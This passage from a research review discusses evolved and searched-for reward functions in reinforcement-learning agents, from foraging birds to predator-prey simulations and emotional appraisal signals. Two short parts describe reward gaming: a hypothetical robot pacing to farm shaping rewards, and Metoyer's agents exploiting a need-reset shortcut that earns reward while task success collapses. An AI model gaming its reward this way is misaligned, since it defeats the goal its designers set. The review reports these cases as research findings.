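The random bird avoids this trap because it never acts on its model. The bird with the best reward has the same faulty model, but the novelty term discourages it from repeating itself, so it searches the corridors one after another. It still needs the reward for eating, because without it the bird would have little reason to eat a worm when it found one.

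### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a matter of degree

Psychologists call behaviour extrinsically motivated when an animal does it for a specific outcome, such as food, and intrinsically motivated when the animal does it for its own sake. For example, monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating. The best reward functions in the simulations contain something like both kinds of motivation, although the search did not distinguish between them.

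Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to reproductive success. Sex is more directly connected to it than childhood play is, but both only make it more likely. Even eating, on this view, is rewarding because of what it usually leads to. Rewards lie on a continuum from food through water and boxes to novelty.

This seems right about where rewards come from, but intrinsic and extrinsic motivation may still work differently inside an animal. A reward for novelty, unlike one for sweetness, requires some memory of what the animal has already done. Singh and colleagues recognise that typical intrinsic rewards often depend on an animal's internal state. Their explanation is that the agent's body and memory are the same in every environment it might be born into, so a reward function can safely use them.

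### What the agent lacks

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argued that a person who understood the world perfectly would do best by trying to have as many descendants as possible. In their view, evolution favors valuing eating and sex for their own sake only because nobody understands the world that well. If they are right, the best reward should lose its advantage over fitness as the agent's limits are removed.

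Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this with the bird and the worms in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. In their first version, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Eight steps were enough to reach a worm from any position and eat it. A special reward didn't help birds that planned eight or more steps ahead, because the fitness-based reward already led them to act optimally. It also didn't help birds that didn't plan at all, because they ignored rewards and moved at random. The benefit was greatest for birds in between, and in some cases the best reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

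They then returned to the bird that cannot see distant worms and compared it with a more capable bird, which kept track of where the worm could still be. In runs of 200,000 steps, the more capable bird ate about 115 worms per thousand steps. The first bird ate about 75 per thousand steps with the best reward and 6 when moving at random, but with the fitness-based reward it ate fewer than two worms in the entire run. A well-chosen reward thus made up for much, but not all, of what the first bird lacked.

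Another experiment suggests that the best reward depends on which limit the agent has. The grid contained a dark room of two squares that the bird could not tell apart. With the fitness-based reward, birds kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because they expected that they would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward function included a strong penalty for places where the bird's model made errors. Birds that used it took the longer route around the room and did almost as well as possible. The function also included a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried, because a newborn's model is wrong everywhere and the penalty alone would discourage it from learning.

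So a poor model made curiosity useful in the corridors and something closer to wariness useful around the dark room. If the same holds in nature, determining which drives an animal should have requires knowing both its environment and what it is unable to see, remember or work out.

### Shaping rewards

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learner, which is called shaping, but the learner may pursue the extra reward instead of the goal. Suppose a robot earns a point for each step toward a door and loses nothing for stepping back. It could keep earning points forever by pacing back and forth, without ever going through the door.

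Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. (This F is unrelated to fitness.) If γ is 1 and the potential rises by one with each step toward the door, approaching earns a point and retreating loses it again, so pacing earns nothing. Whatever the potential, a policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward guarantees this in every environment.

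This guarantee is useful to an engineer, but it also prevents shaping from doing what the best rewards do in these experiments. The foraging bird already computes the best plan for its model, but the model is wrong. Shaping leaves the best plan for any such model unchanged, so the bird would keep returning to the empty corridor.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that shaping a Q-learner has the same effect as starting it with different value estimates. Further learning gradually replaces these initial estimates, so the effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes could fade during the 10,000 steps without food, before the habit became useful. By contrast, the rewards that psychologists call intrinsic are as lasting as an animal's reward for food.

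Shaping is enough to overcome some limits, however. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, showed in 2011 that if an agent's only limit is how far ahead it can plan, the right potential can fully correct for what lies beyond its horizon. But they also proved that general rewards can do things that shaping cannot. If two routes have the same start, end and number of steps, shaping adds the same total to both, because the potentials of the squares in the middle cancel out. A general reward can favour one of the routes, which matters when the agent makes errors partway through its planning, for instance because it samples only a few of the possible outcomes.

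### Search without ancestors

In the boxes and foraging experiments, the experimenters tested candidate reward functions, covering the possibilities as fully as they could, and noted which gave the highest average fitness. The agents did not reproduce, and successful reward functions were not copied. The definition of r⋆ applies to the result of any search, and Singh and colleagues say explicitly that it does not commit them to any particular evolutionary process.

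The thirst penalty and the reward for novelty therefore lack the history that Tooby and Cosmides require of an emotion. The experimenters picked them because they were useful, but the agents did not inherit them from ancestors. The experiments suggest that if reward functions like these arose in a population and were heritable, selection should favour them over fitness-based ones.

The prediction could fail because a population might never produce the right variant, or might lose it by chance, especially when only a narrow range of values works, as with the thirst penalty. It could also fail because each agent in these experiments lived alone, whereas in a population the best reward for one animal may depend on what the others do. Later researchers replaced the exhaustive search with other methods. Niekum used genetic programming, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*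 used gradient ascent (stepwise adjustment that raises a score). Of these two methods, only genetic programming resembles evolution.

A reward is also optimal only for the environments in P, and *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what happens outside them. The agents had to find keys and open doors in small grid worlds. Each had four "needs", which it could satisfy by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. Reducing a need earned a reward. A search chose the twelve numbers that set how much each need mattered, how far an event reduced it and how quickly it grew back.

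On a task not used in the search, agents with the best reward function from the main search averaged a success rate of 0.457 over training. Agents without any needs averaged 0.004, and agents with a standard novelty bonus averaged 0.064. A hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and door did better, at 0.768, so the search had not found the best possible drives for that task.

Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an additional action that instantly set all their needs to zero. This action did nothing toward the task but earned the reward for satisfying every need. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents without needs had achieved on the task. Metoyer's explanation is that "a selection environment can only select against failures it contains". The shortcut did not exist during the search, so the search could not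 select against reward functions that were vulnerable to it. Animals' inherited drives should have the same weakness when the animals' surroundings change.

### What reward corresponds to in an animal

Singh and colleagues treat primary rewards as innate signals produced by evolution in animals. It is less clear what, if anything, plays this role in people. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that reinforcement learning treats reward both as the signal that updates the agent's estimates of value and as the thing the agent is trying to get, and that these two roles may not belong together.

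Innate responses to food, sex and injury are simple enough to do the first job. If they also did the second, a person's love or scientific work would be only a means to more of these signals, and the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. Reward could instead be the achievement of a person's own goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish, but people learn many of these goals, and that learning already needs an objective.

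De Font-Reaulx's solution is to separate the two jobs by treating a reward signal as evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and increase. The image on the retina is similarly evidence about how far away an object is. A person who knows that a reward signal is artificial can discount it, just as they can discount an optical illusion they recognise. Someone may also want a doughnut less after reading how many calories it contains, although its taste has not changed.

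Metoyer's agents had no such defence. A standard learner does not treat reward as evidence of anything else, so a reward from the reset action counts as much as any other. De Font-Reaulx's proposal is therefore about minds like ours and does not describe the agents in these experiments.

The foraging result also limits what basic value could be. It counts against treating reward signals as evidence about fitness, because the bird did best with a signal that mostly rewarded novelty, and a new step usually yields no worms. As an estimate of the fitness gained at each step, this signal is badly biased, and the bias made it useful. De Font-Reaulx does not equate basic value with fitness, so the result does not refute the proposal, but it leaves open what the signals would be accurate or inaccurate about.

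Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, raise a different doubt, about whether an animal's drives should be treated as things to maximise. An animal needs to keep its body temperature and water balance within survivable limits, not as high as possible. Suppose an animal must gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death no higher than 5%, and foraging carries a risk of 10%. Foraging all the time would exceed that limit, but foraging on a random half of occasions would not. They point out that maximising a single reward never *requires* an agent to mix its actions at random like this, so no such reward can fully represent the animal's goal.

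The objection shows that the set R may leave out the best way to motivate an animal. A single reward can still be useful, since a small penalty for thirst worked well in the 2009 experiment even though thirst was a condition to avoid, not a quantity to optimise. Only a narrow range of penalties worked, which may be a sign that a reward is an awkward substitute for a limit.

Hamidi and Deacon also question whether evolution can explain where rewards come from. They say appealing to evolution "only passes the explanatory burden one level deeper", because it requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. They think a full explanation has to begin with the physics of how such organisms arise. They also suggest that selection might operate within a single brain, among patterns of neural activity that copy themselves and compete. If reward functions were among those patterns, they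 could acquire a history of selection within one lifetime, but this is still a hypothesis.

The demand for a deeper explanation seems fair if the question is what makes something an agent. It weakens less the claim that selection would favour a reward for novelty in a forgetful bird, which can be true however life began. Even so, the formula assumes a great deal. Fitness was the number of worms eaten only because Singh and colleagues defined it that way, whereas under endogenous fitness nobody has to define F.

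## Populations in which rewards evolve through birth and death

Under endogenous fitness, an agent's number of offspring gives little guidance about its individual actions. Its senses supply information constantly, but this information only indirectly reflects how well the agent is doing. *Learning and evolution* suggests that the two sources can work together, because evolution may turn what an agent senses into reinforcement signals that the agent generates for itself. David Ackley and Michael Littman published an early simulation of this kind in 1991. In *Out of Control*, the writer Kevin Kelly reports that Ackley chose death as the teacher because he wanted the least informative one possible.

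### Ackley and Littman's inherited evaluations

Ackley and Littman's agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in and walls to bump into. Each agent has two small neural networks. The *action network* chooses its moves. An agent inherits the starting weights of this network and then changes them by learning. The *evaluation network* rates the agent's current situation with a single number. The agent inherits this network too, but its weights stay fixed for life. The reward is the change in the rating:

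reward = rating now − rating one step ago

Suppose the rating rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as an agent moves toward a plant. The reward is positive, so the agent becomes more likely to make that move again in similar situations. Because the reward depends only on changes in the rating, pacing back and forth earns no net reward, as with the shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues. An agent with a mutation that gives carnivores high ratings would learn to approach them just as readily, and would probably die without offspring.

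Ackley and Littman found that populations that both evolved and learned outlasted the others, and that populations that only learned outlasted those that only evolved. They didn't report how much the results varied, and they left many settings unspecified. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each type of agent, recording when the last agent in each trial died. They also tested agents that used short lists of soft if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives mean survival times in steps, counting trials that reached the 2,000-step limit as 2,000.

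| Type of population | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075.5 | 1,277.1 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 1,149.1 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 1,013.0 |
| Fixed random weights | 905.4 | not tested |

The order of the first three rows matches the original finding, but adding evolution to learning lengthened survival by only 6% for neural networks and 11% for rule lists. Replacing the networks with rule lists lengthened it more. Neural populations that only evolved died sooner than agents moving at random, which lasted 863.8 steps on average. This is probably because the 2,000-step limit allows few generations, which gives selection little chance to act.

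Ackley and Littman followed some populations for more than three million steps and saw two slower effects. The first was the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that agents once had to learn gradually became innate. Early agents learned to approach plants, for example, and later ones did so from birth. The second was *shielding*. Once an agent's inborn behaviour is good enough, a faulty evaluation network does it little harm, so selection stops removing the fault. An inherited evaluation could therefore help a lineage for a long time and then decay without visibly changing the agents' behaviour.

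Kelly also describes an experiment in which Ackley edited the genes of well-adapted agents so that they could exploit resources they had been missing. The edited agents did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. Kelly gives no figures, so this is weak evidence, but it illustrates the difficulty that, under endogenous fitness, a trait can help its bearer and still endanger the population.

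### Rewards for food and movement

From 2005, Kenji Doya worked on related problems with Stefan Elfwing and Eiji Uchibe, using *embodied evolution*, in which agents reproduce among themselves under local rules. In a 2011 study, they evolved supplementary rewards together with settings that govern learning. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), Kanagawa and Doya set out to evolve the whole reward function.

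Their agents are discs that move around a walled two-dimensional arena by pushing with a left and a right motor. An item of food adds one unit of energy. Every step costs a little energy and harder pushing costs more, so an agent has to eat at least once every 500 to 1,000 steps. The probability of dying at a given step depends on energy e and age t:

h(t, e) = A / (1 + B exp(Ce)) + D exp(Gt)

where A, B, C, D and G are positive constants. The first term is the risk from hunger, which shrinks as energy rises. The second is the risk from ageing, which grows exponentially. The probability of having a child rises with energy along an S-shaped curve. A child appears near its parent, takes 40% of the parent's energy and inherits its reward function with random changes. It starts with an untrained network and has to learn how to behave.

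The reward function has two inherited weights, one for food and one for movement:

reward = w₁ × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × (motor output)

Both weights began close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was almost always positive in all five runs, and usually above 4, with a maximum of 10. Kanagawa and Doya compared this with the effect of mutation alone, which makes the weights drift away from zero in every direction. The consistently positive food weight is therefore good evidence that selection favoured a reward for eating.

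Kanagawa and Doya expected the movement weight to become negative, like fatigue, because moving uses energy. It became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two. They suggest that a reward for movement helps newborns, which have not yet eaten and so have no other reason to move. The same reward could hinder an adult that already knows how to forage, and agents in this model keep it for life.

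The difficulty of finding food also affected how the reward weights evolved. In a smaller arena with the same supply of food, agents lived much longer and ate more, and neither weight evolved far from zero. The same happened when the food always grew around the centre. When it moved from corner to corner, the movement weight became mostly negative in all five runs. Selection on rewards appears to need a world where learning well affects survival, and it has too little effect when food is too plentiful.

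In one version of the arena, some items were poison, which reduced an agent's energy when eaten, and agents could tell them apart from ordinary food. The reward for poison was positive in most runs, although smaller than the reward for food, even though selection would be expected to make it negative. The reward for a food with little energy also varied widely, from negative to positive. Kanagawa and Doya compare these differences to individual preferences. Drift could also explain them, since mutation without selection would make weights wander in different directions in different runs. A third possibility is that, because a child inherits all its weights from one parent, a harmful liking for poison can spread when it happens to accompany a useful liking for food.

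The experimenters also had to tune the costs that agents incur by living. In ten test runs with the chosen costs, no population died out within about a million steps. When they doubled the basic cost per step, 90% of populations died out.

### Adding predators

In their 2025 model, Kanagawa and Doya put two species in a larger arena. Prey eat food items as before, and one new item appears every two steps. Predators are 1.4 times as wide as prey and eat them by touching them with their mouths, which gives a predator 60% of the energy its victim had. For a prey animal, the change in energy at each step is

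items eaten − a × (motor force) − b

and for a predator it is

0.6 × (energy of the prey eaten) − a′ × (motor force) − b′

where a and a′ are the costs of pushing and b and b′ the costs of staying alive. The probability of having a child is

κ / (1 + exp(ζ − βe))

where e is energy, κ is the highest possible probability, and ζ and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. Prey need between 20 and 30 units to reproduce and predators between 240 and 260, so a predator has to catch many prey for each child. As in the earlier model, hunger and age both raise the risk of death.

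Each animal has 32 distance sensors spread over the 120 degrees in front of it. A sensor reads 1 when something touches the animal and 0 when nothing is in range, and there are separate readings for prey and predators. Both species inherit four reward weights:

reward = w₁ × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × (effort) + 0.1 × w₃ × (nearness of prey) + 0.1 × w₄ × (nearness of predator)

Effort is the motor force as a fraction of its maximum, and nearness is the highest reading for that species on any sensor. For a predator, "items eaten" means prey.

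Take a prey animal with weights of 10 for eating, 5 for effort, −10 for other prey and −20 for predators. These are invented values, but the two negative ones lie in the range where most late prey in one run ended up. At some step it eats one item while pushing at half its maximum force. Another prey animal gives a reading of 0.2 and a predator gives 0.6. The reward is

10 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−10) × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−20) × 0.6 = 10 + 0.025 − 0.2 − 1.2 = 8.625

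For this animal, the reward for a meal exceeds the punishment for having a predator in view during the same step. But the punishment is 1.2 for every step the predator stays that close, and after nine steps the total exceeds the reward for the meal. If the animal has not eaten, its reward for the step is −1.375. A relative with a predator weight of +20 would receive +1.2 for the same sight and could learn to seek out predators.

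Newborns inherit no trained policy, so they have no inborn behaviour that could make a bad reward function harmless. The shielding that Ackley and Littman described therefore cannot occur.

### Fearful loners and fearless groups

Kanagawa and Doya ran the model five times for 10.24 million steps each. In that time the prey went through about 500 generations and the predators about 50. The two populations rose and fell in cycles of roughly a million steps, much as predator-prey equations predict. The weight for eating became strongly positive in both species.

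Among the prey, the predator weight was mostly negative in three runs and mostly positive in two. Taken alone, this is poor evidence that selection favours fear, because a weight that drifted at random would often give three negative runs out of five. In the two runs where prey were attracted to predators, they were also strongly attracted to one another. Kanagawa and Doya hypothesise that living in groups protected these prey well enough to make individual avoidance unnecessary. The predators in these runs evolved almost no reward for the sight of prey, possibly because the prey approached them.

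In one run, the prey divided into two lineages after about five million steps. The first mainly had positive weights for predators, and its members lived in larger groups. Members of the second had negative weights for both predators and other prey. They were more often alone and turned more sharply when a predator was close. The second lineage outnumbered the first between eight and nine million steps, but prey attracted to other prey were still being born after that.

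The turning is the main behavioural evidence that the negative weight works like fear. However, the weight punishes the *sight* of a predator, so a prey animal that turns its back on one ends the punishment whether or not it gets away. Turning is also the natural first move in an escape, because the animal's motors are at the back. Selection is unlikely to have favoured looking away if it did nothing for survival, but turning alone does not show whether the animal is fleeing or only looking away.

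Lineages with opposite rewards coexisted in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a strategy may do well partly because most other agents are using a different one. If so, these populations have no single optimal reward function of the kind that Singh and colleagues defined.

### Stronger predators and scarcer food

Varying how dangerous predators are gives better evidence that they cause the fear. Kanagawa and Doya gave predators small, medium or large mouths, which changes how accurately they must aim to catch prey. The average number of prey fell from 398 with small mouths to 349 with medium and 331 with large ones. When predators had larger mouths, the prey evolved more negative weights for predators, more positive weights for one another and smaller weights for eating. Drift alone is unlikely to make the weights change with mouth size in this way.

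A sixth run with large mouths ended early and showed something close to selection as it happened. The number of prey collapsed as the average predator weight among them dropped sharply. Kanagawa and Doya infer that the predators were eating the prey with the higher weights. The predators then died out, just after evolving strong rewards for eating and for the sight of prey.

In four of the five surviving runs with large mouths, the predators' weight for eating was negative, so a successful hunt was punishing. They could still feed, because a large mouth makes it easy to touch prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the negative weight keeps hunting sustainable. This recalls Ackley's edited agents, but it is hard to see how selection would produce such restraint, since all the other predators benefit when one holds back, and a greedier predator gets more energy and has more young. The restraint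 might spread if it mainly spared prey for a predator's own offspring nearby. Or the weight may have mattered so little to predators with large mouths that it drifted.

When food grew more slowly, more prey evolved to avoid one another. Stronger predators had the opposite effect. The difference is probably because animals that forage in a group have to share food. Food scarcity had little effect on fear. The prey were hungrier, but they were hunted less often because the average number of predators fell from 23 to 18.

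With extra food, most prey were attracted to predators, even though predators were slightly more numerous. This is the least reliable of the comparisons, because populations died out so often that Kanagawa and Doya needed 13 runs to get five usable ones. The surviving populations may not show what selection typically does when food is plentiful.

### No fear of pitfalls

To test whether any kind of danger would produce fear, Kanagawa and Doya removed the predators and scattered stationary pitfalls around the arena. Touching one took away ten units of energy, about half of what a prey animal needs to survive comfortably. The agents inherited a reward weight for the sight of pitfalls instead of predators. In all five runs that avoided extinction, this weight became positive, so seeing a pitfall increased an agent's reward.

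Food explains at least part of this. Food items accumulated around the pitfalls, so an agent that approached them found more to eat, and many agents died there. An agent with plenty of energy could also survive a collision, and some survived three or four. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear of predators probably depends on predators hunting, killing and multiplying.

Unlike predators, pitfalls are stationary, do limited damage, stay constant in number and have food around them. Any of these differences might account for the result, and the experiment cannot determine which ones do. If pitfalls killed on contact and food grew elsewhere, a fear of them might well evolve. The experiment does show that a hazard can be harmful without a fear of it evolving, and that an attraction to danger can spread when food is often found near it.

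The agents evolved a negative reward weight for one another in every run with pitfalls, whereas prey living with predators evolved a positive one in most runs. This supports the idea that grouping is worthwhile because of predators, not because of a general advantage of company.

### What the designers supplied

Kanagawa and Doya designed the sensory channels and the form of the reward, while selection determined the signs and sizes of four numbers. A newborn does not have to learn to recognize predators, because its sensors already detect them separately from everything else. Kanagawa and Doya also made the effect of seeing a predator proportional to its nearness. The formula has no term that combines two inputs, so a starving prey animal and a well-fed one find the same predator equally punishing, and having company does not reduce the punishment. An animal's energy level is an input to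 its network, so it can learn to take more risks when hungry, but the reward itself does not change.

Kanagawa and Doya also made reproduction automatic, so their agents do not need a drive to reproduce. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) built a population in which agents chose when to mate and learned from a reward based on energy. As the agents learned, they lost interest in mating. The experimenters solved the problem by adding a reward that made mating always pleasant. They wrote this reward by hand, but selection should favour rewards like it wherever agents choose whether to reproduce.

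Designers can also fix the entire reward and leave none of it to evolve. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) reward an agent at every step for the copies of its genes in the population. A relative counts in proportion to the genes it shares. With 32 genes, for example, the agent itself counts as 1 and a child with 16 matching genes counts as 0.5. When the agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies expected to exist afterwards.

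In a version of the world where relatives had identical genes, agents first learned to attack everyone they met. As they became better at finding food and began to reproduce, violence within families increased until the agents learned to spare their kin. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on some of their stored food, and the population grew. This altruistic behaviour developed without any evolved social reward.

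This is compatible with the finding that fitness itself makes a poor reward. Abrantes and colleagues gave their agents a running count of gene copies, which no animal has, and the agents' networks kept improving across training episodes instead of starting over in each lifetime. Prey that have to learn everything in one lifetime from their own senses need cruder signals. One such signal is the evolved weight for other prey, which is the same for siblings and strangers.

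## Evolved reward signals that resemble emotional appraisals

Selection could change the weights in Kanagawa and Doya's reward formula but not add new terms. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the formula itself evolve. They then compared the information in the best formulas with the information that, according to one psychological theory, people use when they react emotionally to an event.

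### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theory holds that an emotion arises from how a person evaluates a situation, which would explain why two people can react differently to the same event. A thunderstorm may dismay a couple marrying outdoors and delight a farmer whose crops need rain. The evaluations, or *appraisals*, cover aspects of almost any situation, such as whether it is new or pleasant, whether it affects the person's goals and whether the person can cope with it. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in reinforcement learning agents and robots*, give the example of anger. An angry person has judged that a situation harms their goals and that somebody is responsible, and also feels some power to respond.

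The textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* describes how the psychologist Klaus Scherer groups appraisals into four checks. A person checks whether an event is relevant to them, what it implies, whether they can cope with it and whether it fits personal and social norms. They repeat the checks as the event unfolds. Other theorists have somewhat different lists. For example, *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* (Ellsworth and Scherer, 2003) shows that another theory has "attentional activity" where Scherer has novelty.

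A single appraisal does not amount to an emotion. In Scherer's scheme, elation and despair both tend to follow events that are sudden and hard to predict, so they must differ in other appraisals, such as whether the event helps or harms the person's goals. A novelty signal is therefore at most one component of an emotion.

Moerland and colleagues think appraisal theories describe the structure of emotion well but explain less about where appraisals come from or how they relate to evolution. Simulations are one way to study this. If simulated agents evolve appraisals because these help with ordinary tasks such as finding food, animals may have evolved them for similar reasons.

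### Evolving good and bad

The most basic appraisal is *valence*, whether something is good or bad. Damoulas (2004), in *Evolving A Sense Of Valency*, tried to evolve it in agents with one or two internal drives. In one version of the model, evolution set the rewards and the agents learned from them by Q-learning. A second version was similar, but a neural network computed the rewards. In the third, the agents did not learn, and evolution directly set how good or bad each behaviour was.

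In a stable environment, all three versions produced agents that valued the right behaviours. When Damoulas made the effects of actions flip at intervals, only the two versions with learning coped. Damoulas attributes this to the separation between what an agent inherits and what it becomes during its life. An inherited liking for an action becomes a mistake as soon as the action's effect changes, but a reward for satisfying a drive remains correct, and the agent only has to learn which action now satisfies it.

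Gillian Hayes, who supervised this thesis, later reported with Matthijs Snel (2008) that evolved evaluations did better in an unstable environment when they depended on the agent's internal drives than when they depended only on its perceptions.

Damoulas also argues that the sense of good and bad explains why feelings are pleasant or unpleasant. In Damoulas's example, if hitting their heads on cave walls had helped our ancestors to survive, people would enjoy the pain. This is plausible for mild sensations such as wind on the face, another of the examples, but many people would doubt that a sensation they enjoyed could still be pain. The simulations don't settle this question, since they model only the evaluations. Even these evaluations depended strongly on the fitness function and discount factor, so what was good for the agents partly reflected a designer's choices.

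### Evolving a formula

*Genetic programming* is an evolutionary algorithm in which each genotype is a small program or formula. It can produce rewards whose form nobody wrote down in advance. Suppose that two agents have these reward formulas:

(2 × food) − visits

food + (value × distance)

Here "visits" is how often the agent has been in its current state, "value" is its estimate of future reward, and "distance" is how far it seems to be from its goal. Crossover moves a part of one formula into the other. If "value × distance" takes the place of "visits", the child's formula is

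(2 × food) − (value × distance)

Mutation might then change the 2 to a 3, or the minus to a plus.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) was among the first papers to apply this method to rewards. Ackley and Littman had evolved evaluations nearly twenty years earlier, but as the weights of a neural network. Niekum used the world in which Singh and colleagues had found the thirst penalty. When the formulas could depend on hunger and thirst, the best evolved one led to higher fitness than the best reward from the exhaustive search. That search had tried only a fixed set of values, which evolution could refine.

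Niekum then added the agent's position as an input, which improved the result slightly. In other tests, he added two or four random numbers as inputs. These slowed progress relatively little, which suggests that selection can leave useless inputs out of a formula. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), Niekum, Barto and Spector suggest that searching for rewards is most useful when agents may face many different environments, when the environment changes, or when lives are short. Most animals face all of these conditions.

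### Five signals from foraging

Sequeira and colleagues adapted Niekum's approach in four steps.

1. They generated a random population of reward formulas. The ingredients included how often the agent had visited a state, the value it associated with an action, and its apparent distance from an estimated goal.
2. For each formula, they let an agent learn in a set of small grid worlds where it hunted prey. Its fitness was the total amount of prey it caught.
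3. They kept the fittest formulas and changed the others by mutation and crossover, and repeated this until the results converged.
4. They reduced the best formulas to a small set of general signals that could reproduce them as weighted sums.

Each world had a feature that was hard for an agent with limited senses to handle. In one, a fence became harder to cross each time the agent crossed it, up to a limit. In another, the value of the prey depended on the season.

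The fourth step yielded five signals.

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fitness | The immediate external reward that the agent expects from an action |
| Value | The long-term reward that the agent expects from the action |
| Advantage | How good the action is compared with the best one available |
| Predictability | How likely the action is to lead to a particular state |
| Novelty | How new a state is, given what the agent has observed before (as a negative number) |

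In the earlier notation, value is roughly Q(s, a), and advantage is Q(s, a) minus the largest Q-value in the same state. If the best action is worth 0.9 and another is worth 0.6, the second has an advantage of −0.3. Sequeira and colleagues count only four of the signals as new, because fitness is the reward the agent would have had anyway.

The effect of a signal depends on its weight. A reward formula that gives novelty a positive weight leads the agent to explore, while a negative weight leads it to stay in familiar places. Either tendency might be useful, as with the birds in the corridors and the dark room.

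Sequeira and colleagues then tested the signals in larger worlds modelled on the video game Pac-Man. In most of these worlds, Pac-Man had to reach a central cell to finish, and in some of them a ghost made this difficult. The researchers used weighted sums of the five signals as rewards and sampled many combinations of weights. The best combinations led to better performance than the external reward alone and partly made up for what the agent could not perceive.

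The Pac-Man result shows that the additional signals were useful outside the worlds in which they had evolved, but a different set might have done as well or better. The evolved formulas did not carry over, because the experimenters searched for new weights. Such a search is unlikely to produce a reward worse than the external one, which is among the signals it can use.

### How surprising is the match?

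Sequeira and colleagues compared their signals with five appraisal dimensions from Ellsworth and Scherer: novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, motivational bases (roughly, what matters for a person's needs and goals), power and coping, and social dimensions. They concluded that the signals have properties that can be related to how people and animals evaluate their surroundings.

The match is closest for novelty. Some theorists divide novelty into familiarity, suddenness and predictability, so the predictability signal fits there too. The fitness signal is a little like pleasantness because it evaluates an immediate outcome, while value and advantage relate to goals. Coping is harder to match to any of the five signals. Predictability may help an agent cope, but a person can foresee a disaster and still be unable to prevent it. None of the signals concerns other agents, so the social dimension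 has no counterpart.

In a separate paper, *Learning by Appraising*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) built rewards by hand from four appraisal dimensions, so the rewards resembled appraisals by design. The result of the evolutionary search is better evidence that appraisals are useful, because appraisal theory did not guide that search.

The search, however, built its signals from quantities that many learning agents already compute. A Q-learner estimates values, and the difference between two of them is an advantage. The agents in this study also learned a model of their world, from which they estimated how likely each outcome was. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their signals rely on information that most reinforcement learning algorithms use. They see this as a strength because it makes the signals easy to use in other agents, but it also makes the result less surprising.

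Distance to the goal dropped out and is not one of the five signals. Moerland and colleagues describe an earlier model by the same group in which closeness to the goal represented motivational relevance, so distance would also have counted as a match with appraisal theory if it had survived. When almost any ingredient would match some appraisal dimension, a match is little evidence that evolution has rediscovered appraisal.

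A harder test would start with many informative ingredients, only some of which had counterparts in appraisal theory, and check whether those survived more often than the rest. Niekum's random numbers would not be enough, because any useful signal should do better than noise. Without such a test, the experiment supports only the more modest conclusion that some of the information people use in appraisals can help a learner with limited senses find food.

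### Dissatisfaction or optimism

People get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want, and both habits can make them unhappy. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether these habits might nevertheless help a learner. They gave Q-learning agents the reward

w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the ordinary reward for the task and the w's are weights. The second term is the difference between what the agent gets and what it expected. As an outcome becomes familiar, the expectation catches up and the term shrinks, which resembles habituation. The third term compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level ρ.

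Dubey and colleagues searched a grid of possible weights and aspiration levels, so this reward function did not evolve. They placed the agents in a seven-by-seven grid world where food gave a reward of 1, poison gave −1 and some squares were hard to leave. The table shows the average total ordinary reward collected by the best agents of three types.

| World | Ordinary reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only |
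|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 |
| Agent moves to a random place after each meal (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 |

In the third world, agents that combined expectation with comparison did better still, with an average of 2,846.

Comparison helps because it encourages exploration. In the first world, the best aspiration level was 0.9, so an ordinary empty square gave a reward proportional to −0.9. This pushed the agent to try new squares, much as the small hunger penalties did in the boxes experiment. If the aspiration level is too high, the agent's estimates become so negative that it may learn a poor policy. An agent with a level of −0.1 gets a positive reward on an empty square, so it will probably never find the food.

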